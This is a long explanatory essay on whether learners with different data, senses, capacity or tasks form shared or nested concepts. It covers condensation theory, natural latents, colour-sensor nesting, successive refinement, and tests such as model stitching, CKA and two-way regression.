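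Abram Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The filing system is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch. Material that two answers share should therefore go in one notebook with both tags, so that the clerk never fetches two copies. Material for a single answer should go in a notebook with only that tag, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it for other questions. Condensation therefore favours an organised library, whereas ordinary compression would make the whole library as short as possible, even if the result was an unreadable jumble.

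In the theory, each set of questions is a set Q of observations that someone wants to reconstruct. The conditioned score for Q is the sum of the entropies of all the latents whose scopes overlap Q. Each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents with larger scopes that include its own. This is because a clerk who fetches a notebook on fluid mechanics will also have fetched the more general one on differential equations, so the fluid mechanics notebook needn't repeat what the general one contains. The score can never be lower than the joint entropy of the observations in Q, because the latents have to be sufficient to reconstruct them. A condensation is perfect if the score equals the joint entropy for every Q.

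Kirchner compares three ways to organise the three-word texts. The first stores each word in full and has no latent for the topic. The second stores the topic once, with all three words as its scope, plus one bit for each word. The third wrongly limits the topic's scope to words 2 and 3, so it has to store the first word in full.

| Words wanted | Joint entropy (bits) | Words stored in full | Topic covers all three | Topic covers only 2 and 3 |
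|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the second scheme is perfect. The others pay for the topic more than once.

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 gives the exact conditions for a perfect condensation. First, each observation in a latent's scope must determine that latent on its own. Second, the latents must form a hierarchy in which those with larger scopes account for all the dependence between those with smaller ones. The definition of these models also requires that the latents contributing to an observation be enough to reconstruct it.

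The agreement theorem (Theorem 5.15) applies when two learners both have perfect condensations of the same observations. For any scope, each learner has a collection of latents with that scope or a larger one that includes it, and each learner's collection determines the other's. The translation result for two natural latents is a special case, in which one latent covers all the observations and everything else is specific to a single observation.

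The agreement applies to these collections, but individual latents need not match. Suppose that one learner's latent for a word is 1 for "cat" and "hammer" and 2 for "dog" and "saw", while another learner's is 1 for "cat" and "saw" and 2 for "dog" and "hammer". Either latent identifies the word when combined with the topic, so both condensations are perfect. But the two latents are independent, so knowing one leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the other. Someone who compared only these two latents would find them as unrelated as the halves and the rim of the pixel board, even though the two learners' systems contain the same information at every level.

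Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect condensations, where some information that belongs at one scope has leaked into latents at neighbouring scopes. Recovering one learner's collection may then require a slightly larger collection from the other. The theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty. The bound depends on how far the latents depart from the hierarchy of independence in Theorem 5.10 and how well the observations reveal them.

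Nobody seems to have tested this agreement on neural networks. Kirchner computed the score for features of small language models, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the best possible score. They did worse than a standard statistical method when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder split it into separate yes-or-no features for individual words. These results show that the score can be used to compare tools. As Kirchner points out, they don't show that two descriptions with good scores contain the same concepts, which is the claim that matters for a shared set of abstractions.

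### When do individual latents match?

Few real data sets allow a perfect condensation, because one observation seldom reveals every latent behind it. In July 2026 Eisenstat described a looser standard called almost perfect condensation. It requires the model to have a limited number of latents. Any large enough sample of the observations in a latent's scope must nearly determine the latent, though a single observation need not. Groups of latents must also be nearly independent given the broader latents they share.

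Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and every die contributes to many observations. A single total gives little information about either die, but with enough totals one can estimate the bias of every die. The biases can therefore serve as the latents of an almost perfect condensation.

How closely two such models match depends on whether their latents are well separated. Latents are well separated if, for any two in the same model, at least one contributes to many observations that the other doesn't affect. The threshold for "many" depends on the number of observations needed to reconstruct a latent. For example, dice that contribute to very different sets of totals are well separated.

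If both models are well separated, their latents match one to one, and each latent nearly determines its partner. This is the best case for the shared-set claim. Two learners that have fully modelled the dice will each have one concept per die. A learner that has modelled only some of the dice presumably has a subset of those concepts, but the result covers only complete models.

If only one model is well separated, the other model's latents fall into groups, and each group matches one latent of the well-separated model. For example, one learner might have a single latent for a die's bias, while a second learner has one latent for how often the die shows a six and another, with a slightly different scope, for the relative frequencies of the other numbers. The second learner's scheme is a refinement of the first's, because it divides each shared concept into smaller ones. Together, the latents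 in each group carry nearly the same information as the latent they match, so the learners differ mainly in how they divide their knowledge.

If neither model is well separated, the only remaining guarantee is that each latent in one model is a function of a small set of latents in the other, and vice versa. Translation is still possible, but expressing one concept may take several of the other learner's concepts, and those may also be needed to express other concepts. By the pairwise test, the individual concepts can cut across each other. This is closer to rivalry with partial translation than to two learners choosing from one set.

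Eisenstat stated these three results informally, without proofs. A researcher has since proved two concrete cases in a version of the theory that uses the lengths of computer programs instead of entropy. The same researcher suspects that the one-to-one match needs an extra assumption, such as that no latent is superfluous. Other work has connected the new standard to the original score. A low conditioned score implies both the reconstruction condition and the independence condition, but the reverse holds only with a stronger reconstruction condition.

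### The random walk

Eisenstat's random-walk example shows what can happen without good separation. A walker starts at 0 and takes 1,024 steps, each one unit left or right at random. The observations are the walker's positions after each step. A learner can model them by choosing a time, such as step 512, and using the position at that time as a latent for the whole walk. Given that position, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones. The learner then chooses a time within each of the two parts and keeps dividing until it reaches single steps. The result is a tree of latents, each with an interval of the walk as its scope.

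Any choice of cut points produces exactly the right independences, so nothing in the data favours step 512. Suppose learner A makes its first cut there and learner B makes its first cut at step 400. Each learner's most important latent is the position at its first cut, and neither latent comes close to determining the other. The position at step 512 has a standard deviation of 22.6 units and an entropy of about 5.5 bits. Knowing the position at step 400 still leaves about 4.5 bits of uncertainty about the position at step 512, and knowing the position at step 512 leaves about 4.3 bits about the position at step 400.

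Using a few more of B's latents makes the estimate much more precise. Knowing the position at step 400 reduces the standard deviation for step 512 from 22.6 units to 10.6. If B also has cut points at steps 500 and 520, those two positions reduce it to 2.2 units, or about 2.2 bits of uncertainty. None of B's other latents from before step 500 or after step 520 would improve the estimate, because once those two positions are known, the walk between them is independent of the rest. So two of B's smaller concepts can express A's main concept fairly accurately, and the same is true in the other direction. Eisenstat expects such few-to-one relations for any two reasonably shallow trees, but asks whether a stronger result is possible.

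Both learners choose from the same 1,024 positions and differ only in which ones they treat as important. B's tree also contains the position at step 512, as a minor latent near the bottom. A defender of the shared set could point to this overlap, but the full list of positions is a complete description of the walk, so it isn't a limited set. The candidates for the main latent aren't sparse either, because any two neighboring positions leave only about one bit of uncertainty about each other. If different learners choose their cut points freely, their concepts will be scattered over these near-copies, which contradicts sub-claim 1b.

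Whether the world is more like the dice or the random walk is an empirical question, and much depends on whether the world has gaps between scales. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's position and shape, and others its branches. If the tree is far larger than any branch, a learner can estimate the tree's overall shape without looking at a particular branch, and the latents separate cleanly. If there are boughs, branches and twigs of every size, there is no obvious place to stop describing the tree and start describing its parts.

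An extreme case occurs in the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of sites that each point up or down. Near a critical temperature, the grid forms large regions that contain smaller islands of the same shapes, which contain still smaller islands. Physicists describe these patterns with averaged variables that resemble Eisenstat's latents, and they have more than one scheme for choosing these variables. The agreement theorem's implications for two such schemes are still an open problem. Eisenstat also sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of an ordinary visual scene allow an almost perfect condensation, even under a more flexible definition that accounts for where the points are.

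## Should learners with different data, senses or capacity end up with nested concepts?

The theorems on natural latents assume that two learners agree on the probability of every observation. Real learners read different texts, use different instruments, have different amounts of memory and work on different tasks. Any of these differences can remove the guarantee that one learner's concepts are functions of the other's, but only some of them produce anything like rival concepts.

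### Different data

Suppose Alice learns from the earlier toy texts, whose topic is either animals ("cat" and "dog") or tools ("hammer" and "saw"). Bob learns from texts that are each about one of two households, one owning a cat and a hammer and the other a dog and a saw. The household is as natural a latent for Bob as the topic is for Alice, because any one word identifies it and nothing else connects the words. But if all four words are equally common, knowing a word's topic leaves a full bit of uncertainty about its household, and vice versa. Each learner therefore has an ideal summary of its own data, but the two summaries are independent.

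Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires learners to agree only about the observations it covers, so it still applies to any part of the world that they predict in the same way. Alice and Bob agree on how common each word is, but this doesn't make the theorem useful for them, because their latents exist to explain which words occur together, and they disagree about that.

It would help if both learners went on to read a mixture of the two collections, in texts of 20 words. The mixture has four kinds of text, one for each pair of words. The kind is almost a natural latent, because either half of a text identifies it unless all ten words in that half are the same, which has a chance of 1 in 512. The kind determines the topic of every text from Alice's collection and the household of every text from Bob's. The old concepts still cut across each other, but both learners now have a latent that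 contains them. According to sub-claim 1c, gaps between learners should close in this way. But before the mixture, Alice's data gave her no reason to form Bob's concept.

### Different senses

Learners with different senses don't observe the same variables. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a patient who has several medical examinations. An X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show how the fracture has affected the surrounding tissue, and a blood sample may show whether there is an infection.

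In their model, a list of latent variables describes the situation, and each view of it is a smooth, invertible function of some of these latents. The main example has six latents and four views. The first view depends on every latent except 6, the second on all except 4, the third on all except 5, and the fourth on all except 3. All four views share latents 1 and 2, and the first two also share latents 3 and 5.

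Each view has its own encoder, a network that turns the view into a few numbers. Training rewards the encoders for giving matching outputs when their views show the same situation and for spreading their outputs as widely as possible. The first reward removes everything private to one view, because the other encoders couldn't match it. The second stops the encoders from agreeing trivially, for example by always giving the same output, so they keep everything the views share. Yao and colleagues prove that each encoder's output then contains all the information in the shared latents and nothing else. In simulations with independent latents, the outputs predicted almost all the variation in the shared latents and almost none in the private ones.

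The encoders recover latents 1 and 2 only as a block, so the result allows blends of the two, as does the theorem on natural latents. Comparing views cannot separate them, because every view contains both. The first three views have only latents 1, 2 and 3 in common, so latent 3 can be separated from the block that all four views share if it is independent of the other two. More varied senses therefore let learners make finer distinctions.

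This is encouraging for the shared-set claim, but the model assumes much of what the claim asserts. It assumes that every view depends on a subset of one list of latents, so two learners' information can differ only in which latents it covers, as the dog breeder's and the cat breeder's did. Suppose one learner senses only the rotating gear's velocity ω, another only its temperature T and a third only ω + T. The model can fit any two of these learners by giving each one latent, but it can't fit all three. The first two readings determine the third, so the third isn't a separate latent, and it isn't a subset of the first two either.

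The encoders also learn from paired views of the same situation, and training explicitly rewards them for agreeing. Separately trained networks have neither the pairing nor the reward. *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (Sturma, Drton and colleagues, 2023) studies the harder case where nobody knows which observations from different sources belong together. It gives conditions for recovering the latents that the sources share and the causal links between those latents, but only when each observation is a linear function of the latents.

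Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, keep the paired views but recover individual latents instead of blocks. They also allow a view to have many more dimensions than latents, as an image does. This requires stronger assumptions about causes. Shared latents may influence private ones but not the reverse, private latents of different senses may not influence each other, and the causal links must be sparse. Each sense must also have at least one other sense with which it shares no latents. The four views above fail this last condition, since every pair shares latents 1 and 2. The extra assumptions rule out blends here, so a defender of sub-claim 1b would need reasons to think the world's causal structure satisfies something like them.

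### Cameras and eyes

For colour sensors, we can work out exactly whether two senses nest. Each number a sensor records is a weighted sum of the amounts of light at different wavelengths, where the weights are called sensitivities. If light has only three wavelengths, in amounts b₁, b₂ and b₃, a black-and-white camera records the total, b₁ + b₂ + b₃. One colour sensor records two numbers, b₁ + b₂ and b₃, while another records b₁ and b₂ + b₃. Each colour sensor's two numbers add up to the black-and-white reading, so that reading is a coarsening of both sensors' outputs.

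Neither colour sensor is a coarsening of the other. The first gives the same reading for pure light of wavelength 1 and equally strong light of wavelength 2, which the second can distinguish. The second gives the same reading for wavelengths 2 and 3, which the first can distinguish. If the three pure lights are equally common, each sensor's reading leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the other's. A black-and-white camera needn't be a coarsening of every colour sensor either, since one that responded only to b₁ + b₂ would be a coarsening of the first sensor but not of the second.

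Under the Luther condition, which *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric* (2020) explains, a camera's readings determine what a human eye would register, for every possible light, only if the eye's sensitivities are weighted sums of the camera's. Otherwise the eye can detect some change in the light that the camera misses. *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026) cites measurements of 28 camera models showing that real cameras meet the condition only approximately. It proposes exam papers that smart glasses cannot read, and it rejects printing questions in two inks that look identical to the naked eye, because a camera could probably tell the inks apart. A page that looked blank to honest candidates could then be legible to the glasses.

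People differ in the same way. About 6% of men have deuteranomaly, meaning that one of the eye's three light-sensitive pigments is unusual. They find some colours harder to tell apart, but they can distinguish some pairs of paints that look the same to most people, so their colour vision is not simply a coarser version of everyone else's.

The Luther condition covers every possible light, but the lights that actually occur are less varied. *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric* notes that the reflectance of real surfaces changes smoothly with wavelength. In the three-wavelength example, suppose that b₂ is always the average of b₁ and b₃. Each colour sensor's two numbers are then enough to work out all three amounts, so the sensors become equivalent. Regularities in the environment can therefore make cross-cutting senses match, much as the natural abstraction hypothesis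 would predict. This regularity isn't fully reliable for either cameras or eyes, because lamps, inks and pigments don't always produce smooth spectra.

### Different capacity

Two learners with the same data and senses can form categories that don't nest if one has the capacity for more categories than the other. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A learner sorts values into a fixed number of categories, then guesses each value from its category, aiming for the smallest average squared error. With two categories, the best cut is at 1/2. With three, the best cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3, so the middle category contains values from both of the first learner's categories. A third of values fall in that middle category, and each is equally likely to be above or below 1/2. The average uncertainty about the two-way category given the three-way one, H(two|three), is therefore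 1/3 of a bit. A learner with four categories cuts at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so its categories do nest inside the two-way split. In general, the best splits of a uniform quantity nest only if one number of categories is a multiple of the other.

The learners could make their categories nest, but one of them would have to accept larger errors. If the three-category learner had to keep the cut at 1/2, its best option would be to divide one of the halves in two, which would make its squared error 41% larger than necessary. If the two-category learner cut at 1/3 instead, its own error would be 33% larger. *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering* (Arutyunova and Röglin, 2022) gives worst-case limits for splits judged by their widest category. Requiring the splits to form one hierarchy can multiply the largest radius by up to 4, or the largest diameter by up to 5.83, compared with the best split into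 the same number of categories. A hierarchy within these limits always exists, but its widest category may be several times wider than necessary.

Engineers meet the same problem when they send a short description of some data first and add detail later. The data allow successive refinement if the description at every stage is as good as one designed for that length. *Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) proved that this is possible if and only if the best descriptions form a Markov chain, data → fine → coarse, so that once the fine description is known, the data give no further information about the coarse one. When each description sorts the data into categories, the condition becomes H(coarse|fine) = 0, which is the definition of a coarsening.

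The first example is a single value from a bell curve. The best two-way split is into positive and negative values, and the best four-way split refines it by adding a cut 0.98 standard deviations from the centre on each side. The best eight-way split has cuts at 0 and at 0.50, 1.05 and 1.75 on each side. It doesn't refine the four-way split, because each cut at 0.98 falls inside one of its categories. The mismatch disappears if the learner summarises a long series of independent values together, because it can then always extend the best short description into the best longer one.

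However, long series don't always help. Equitz and Cover also describe a source that produces the numbers 1, 2 and 3, where 1 and 3 are equally likely and 2 is less common. The error is the distance between the guess and the true number. If 2 is rare enough, there is a level of detail at which the best description guesses only 1 or 3. At a cruder level, the best description also guesses 2, because that guess is never off by more than 1. The cruder description then has a category that the finer one lacks.

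In *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) ask whether a coarse summary of data is nested in a finer one when each keeps as much information about a target as it can within a limit on how much it stores about the data. Compression accounts of colour naming use the same trade-off. Where nesting fails, a learner moving to the finer summary has to unlearn something, as students sometimes have to unlearn a simplification that was the best thing to teach beginners. Charvin and colleagues prove that nothing needs unlearning if the data and the target together follow a bell-curve distribution, or if the data completely determine the target. In small numerical examples outside these cases, the information that the coarse summary had and the finer one lacked was typically one or two orders of magnitude smaller than the total.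 This suggests that near-nesting is common, but the examples are much simpler than what large networks learn.

The mismatch is greatest between learners of similar capacity. If one learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into quarters and another divides it into thirds, knowing which quarter a value is in leaves 0.46 bits of uncertainty about which third it is in. With 100 equal categories instead of four, only two straddle a boundary between thirds, and the uncertainty falls to 0.02 bits. A much larger learner's categories therefore come close to nesting within a small one's whatever the data look like, at least along one dimension. This advantage shrinks as dimensions are added. A grid with 11 divisions along each of six dimensions has about 1.8 million cells, but a cut through the middle of one dimension still passes through one cell in 11.

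### Gaps in the data

A uniformly distributed quantity is a hard case because it has no natural places to divide it. If the values instead cluster tightly around 0, 1, 10 and 11, with each cluster equally common, the best two-way split groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11. The best three-way split divides one of those pairs and the best four-way split divides both, so both refine the two-way split.

| Data | Coarser split | Finer split | Bits left about the coarser, given the finer | Bits left about the finer, given the coarser |
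|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Uniform | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform | 3 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Bell curve | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Bell curve | 4 | 8 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| Four clusters | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

A learner that sorts the clusters into three groups can divide either pair equally well. If two learners divide different pairs, knowing one learner's category for an item leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about the other's, as with the dog breeder and the cat breeder. Gaps between clusters therefore keep the learners' categories on one tree, but don't guarantee that one learner's categories nest inside another's.

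Balcan, Blum and Vempala, in *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, provide a framework for studying when similarities are enough to recover a set of categories. One condition, strict separation, requires every item to be more similar to all the members of its own category than to anything outside it. Any two categories that meet this condition are either nested or completely separate. If they partly overlapped, there would be an item x in both, an item a only in the first and an item b only in the second. For the first category to meet the condition, x would have to be more similar to a than to b, and for the second, the opposite. All the categories that meet the condition therefore fit on a single tree.

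No split of the uniform quantity meets the condition, because two values just either side of a cut are closer to each other than to the far ends of their own categories. The result also holds only if both learners judge similarity in the same way, which learners with different senses or aims may not do. Even one badly placed item is enough to violate the condition. The result is best read as explaining why categories such as "dog" and "poodle" nest so reliably, and it doesn't show that categories without clear gaps will also nest.

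### Different tasks

A shared task can force much closer agreement than nesting. Yamins and Rosa Cao proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, an idea that *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) develops further. Any two networks that succeed at a hard task should therefore be alike.

In the theory, layers in two networks are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from changes of scale. For example, a layer with one unit for ω and one for T is weakly but not strongly aligned with a layer whose units respond to ω + T and ω + 2T.

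The nonlinear step between layers separates the two cases. In a common design, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so a graph of its output has a kink at zero. A linear map can't remove a kink, so if one network has a kink where ω crosses zero and the other has one where ω + T does, no linear map can undo the difference between their next layers. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every unit whose kink affects the task has a matching unit in the other network. They measure a task's hardness by the smallest number of such units that a network of that design needs to solve it. For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 800, at least 80% of the units must match.

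A second theorem gives a reason to expect weak alignment. It applies to minimal networks, in which, roughly, no unit in a layer duplicates the work of the others. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at their final layer, the alignment extends back towards the input, layer by layer. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible networks. Both theorems also have versions for approximate alignment.

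Unlike the theorem on natural latents, these results rule out blends where they guarantee strong alignment. But their assumptions are demanding, and nobody has established that trained networks or brains are close to minimal, or that training avoids the exceptional cases. Yamins and Nayebi guess from indirect evidence, such as the continuing gains from larger models, that real tasks use a moderate or high share of a layer's units. In transformers, the design behind most language models, the theorems guarantee strong alignment only inside certain components. They guarantee only weak alignment in the main stream that carries information from layer to layer, so one network's units there could still be blends of another's.

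The theory also covers only two solutions to the same task. The zip starts from matching outputs, so it doesn't apply to networks whose outputs differ. Yamins and Nayebi contrast their result with the platonic representation hypothesis, which concerns networks that have learned different tasks in the same world. They say that alignment is much lower in that case and that the support for it is mostly empirical, but they think similar proofs may soon be possible.

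Some differences between tasks prevent nesting. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) gives a simple example, in which the data have two independent parts and each of two tasks requires a different one. The most efficient summary for each task omits the other part, so neither summary refines the other. These summaries are as unrelated as the halves and the rim in the pixel game, and just as easy for a third learner to combine. Tasks that depend on a blend of variables cause more trouble. If a gear's wear depends only on ω + T, the most efficient learner that predicts only wear will track ω + T and nothing else. The same efficiency that makes networks trained on one task agree can therefore give a learner with another task the kind of concept that should be rare under sub-claim 1b.

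Having more tasks works against this. A learner that performs two tasks perfectly has to distinguish any situations that require different answers in either one, so its partition refines that of an efficient specialist in either task. We therefore have good reason to expect nesting between a specialist and a generalist, and much less reason to expect it between two specialists. Even in the first case, only the information has to nest, and the generalist may not have a specialist's blend as a concept. If the generalist lacks the capacity to do both tasks perfectly and has to approximate, its best boundaries may no longer match the specialists'.

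## How can one test whether one network's representation contains another's?

A trained network's representation of a photograph at one layer may consist of thousands of numbers rather than a category label, and two photographs almost never produce exactly the same numbers. This makes conditional entropy useless if applied literally. If A and B each give every photograph its own pattern of activity, either pattern identifies the photograph and therefore determines the other, so H(A|B) and H(B|A) are both zero however different the networks are. Researchers therefore test whether a *simple* map can recover B's representation from A's, or at least the part that matters for some task. They must also test the reverse direction.

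### Stitching

Suppose networks A and B both classify photographs. A researcher runs a photograph through A up to a chosen layer, applies a simple map to the result, and feeds the output into B's later layers. Training adjusts only the map. If B alone classifies 90% of new photographs correctly and the stitched network classifies 87% correctly, the stitching penalty is 3 percentage points.

The map is usually affine, meaning each number it produces is a weighted sum of the numbers in A's layer plus a constant. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe this as a compromise. Without a map, the test would fail even for two networks that differed only in the order of their units. Retraining all of B's later layers would make the test too easy to pass, because they could learn to classify well from almost any input.

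Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks each develop their own incompatible internals or all end up with roughly the same ones. Their results favoured the second possibility, which they named after the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. The penalty was at most 3 points between networks trained from different random starting points, and at most 5 points between networks trained with human labels and networks trained without them. An untrained network, used as a control, stitched badly, especially at later layers.

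They also found that representations from networks with more training data, more units or longer training could improve a weaker network when stitched into it. Later work has cast doubt on reading this as early evidence for nesting, in which the weaker network holds a poorer version of what the stronger one has.

### Symmetric scores and two-way regression

Most comparisons of networks use a symmetric score, which stays the same when networks A and B are swapped, so it cannot show whether A's representation contains B's. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar A's activity is for each pair of inputs, does the same for B, and correlates the two sets of similarities. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares the two sets of similarities and gives a value between 0 and 1. Mutual nearest neighbours, which Huh and colleagues used for the platonic representation hypothesis,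 counts how many of an input's closest neighbours in A are also among its closest neighbours in B.

Regression can be run in either direction. Forward regression predicts B's activity from A's, and reverse regression predicts A's from B's. Each is scored by R², the share of the predicted network's variance that the prediction explains. The table applies linear CKA and both regressions to simple cases in which a gear's velocity ω, temperature T, mass and position vary independently and by equal amounts.

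| A tracks | B tracks | CKA | Forward R² (A predicts B) | Reverse R² (B predicts A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω, T, mass and position | ω | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| ω and T | ω and mass | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ω and T | ω + T and ω + 2T | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| ω + T | ω + 2T | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first two pairs have the same CKA, but the two regressions show that only the first is nested. CKA also falls when one representation contains extra material. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 useless random numbers to a representation. If the original had 10 independent numbers of the same variance, its CKA with the enlarged version would be about 0.1, even though the enlarged version contains all of the original.

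Two-way regression also has limitations. It gives a perfect score in both directions when one network tracks blends of what the other tracks, because a linear map can undo the blending. It therefore can't test the claim that arbitrary blends are rare (sub-claim 1b). When each representation is a single number, the two values of R² are always equal. R² also gives most weight to whatever varies most. If B tracks 100 quantities of equal variance and A lacks one of them, A still explains 99% of B's variance.

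Neuroscientists have used regressions in both directions for years. An encoding model predicts brain activity from properties of a stimulus, and a decoding model predicts the properties from the activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn that the conclusion depends on which inputs the researcher holds back for testing. A decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog would work on signals from the retina, which has no category for either animal. A decoder shows that a brain region separates cats from dogs only if it succeeds on pictures of cats and dogs that it was not fitted to.

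### What does a perfect stitch prove?

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) connects stitching to information theory. Let Z₁ be A's representation, Z₂ be B's and Y be the correct label. A has all of B's information about the task if I(Y;Z₂|Z₁) = 0, which means that someone who knows Z₁ learns nothing more about the label from Z₂. According to the paper's theorem, this condition holds exactly when A can be stitched into B without changing B's average loss. The theorem assumes that the stitching map can be any function and that B's later layers make the best possible use of Z₂.

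The theorem is correct in one direction. If A has all of B's information about the label, some map allows B's later layers to do at least as well as before. But the converse can fail. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss, and A and B are sensors that each report it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Feeding A's report into B's later layers gives exactly the same average loss as feeding in B's own, so each sensor stitches perfectly into the other. Yet the two reports disagree on 18% of tosses, and someone who knows A's report would learn another 0.21 bits about the coin from B's. The proof shows only that A is at least as informative as B on average, but its conclusion requires that B add nothing to what A provides. The conclusion does follow if B is always right, because A must then determine the label as well.

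Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing outputs one input at a time. If the stitched network gives B's answer for every photograph, including those B gets wrong, A's representation determines B's answer.

Real stitching maps are restricted to certain kinds of functions, so Almudévar and Ortega restate their results in terms of usable information, an idea from a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues. Usable information is how much a representation reduces the uncertainty of a limited class of predictors, such as linear ones. Suppose a representation consists of ω and T, each measured from its average, and the label is whether they have the same sign. The representation determines the label, but a linear predictor does no better than chance. Almudévar and Ortega show that the loss added by the best available map equals the usable information about the label that B's representation provides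 beyond A's. Their definition lets a predictor use either representation but not combine them, so this quantity is zero for the two sensors.

For practical use, Almudévar and Ortega propose a directional score, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by B's own. In the earlier example, 87% divided by 90% gives a score of 0.97. One high score is evidence only that A has what B needs for the task. Claiming that A and B are equivalent requires high scores in both directions, so they use the lower score as their overall measure.

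The choice of task also matters, because a high score on a coarse task is weak evidence of containment. If A and B have the same information about a fine task, such as naming a dog's breed, they have the same information about any coarser task whose answer follows from it, such as telling dogs from cats. The finest task is reconstructing the entire input. Having the same information about a coarse task doesn't imply the same for a finer one, since two networks could both separate dogs from cats while only one distinguished the breeds. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups. Scores for the 20 groups were at least as high as for the 100 classes, with rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training.

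Their main experiment compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers, which covered 14 designs and six data sets. They stitched every pair in both directions and subtracted one accuracy ratio from the other. The differences peaked at zero, probably because neighbouring layers are nearly identical, but the distribution had heavy tails. They plotted it without reporting what share of pairs exceeded any particular gap. The result shows that stitching in only one direction is often misleading. It is much weaker evidence that different learners have nested concepts, because the pairs include layers at different depths, where some asymmetry is expected. The evidence is also limited because all the networks were supervised classifiers and each comparison was between networks of the same broad type.

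### Cycle nearest neighbours

Another directional test uses only the distances between inputs. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare models of images, 3D shapes and language. For each input, the test finds the k nearest neighbours in representation Y, then finds the k nearest neighbours of each of those in representation X. The score from X to Y is the share of inputs that reappear among their own second set of neighbours. Swapping X and Y gives the score in the other direction.

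The two scores are always equal when k = 1 but can differ when k is larger. Zhang and colleagues give an example with six items that each representation places on a line. X puts them at 15, 26, 49, 60, 87 and 90, and Y puts them at 34, 56, 58, 57, 63 and 37. With k = 2, the score is 5/6 from X to Y and 1/2 from Y to X.

This example also shows that the test does not measure containment. Both representations give all six items different positions, so each fully determines the other, yet the scores are far apart. Zhang and colleagues found in artificial data that a difference in how tightly the points cluster can create a gap by itself. They interpret the gap as showing which representation has the more coherent neighbourhoods. But stretching a representation in some places and squeezing it in others can change how coherent its neighbourhoods are without adding or removing any information.

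### Maps that do the work themselves

Regression and stitching avoid this dependence on distances, but their results depend heavily on which maps are allowed. Allowing a richer family of maps can only raise the best possible score. Almudévar and Ortega confirmed this for R² by fitting rotations, rotations with rescaling, and unrestricted affine maps to the same pairs of layers.

The extreme case of an overly flexible map comes from research on causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher maps parts of the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, intervenes on both and checks whether the effects match. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm, so a match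 is no evidence that the network carries out that algorithm. Requiring linear maps makes the test informative again, but only if networks encode the variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have developed clearly non-linear representations, but as of that paper, nobody had found a causal variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

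Stitching can give surprisingly high accuracy even with an affine map. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network on plain patches of colour and another on grey handwritten digits. They stitched the first into the second, using patches of colour as inputs and treating each colour as a digit. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. In another experiment, they replaced the first network with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each class, and stitched it into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was about 5% at the first block of layers, 97% at the third and 100% from the fourth onwards, compared with 76% for the ImageNet network itself.

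They attribute these successes mainly to clustering. If A's activity forms one tight cluster per class, an affine map can generally move each cluster to where B's later layers will classify it correctly. The map can even be trained to move clusters to the wrong places. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching still worked, especially at later layers.

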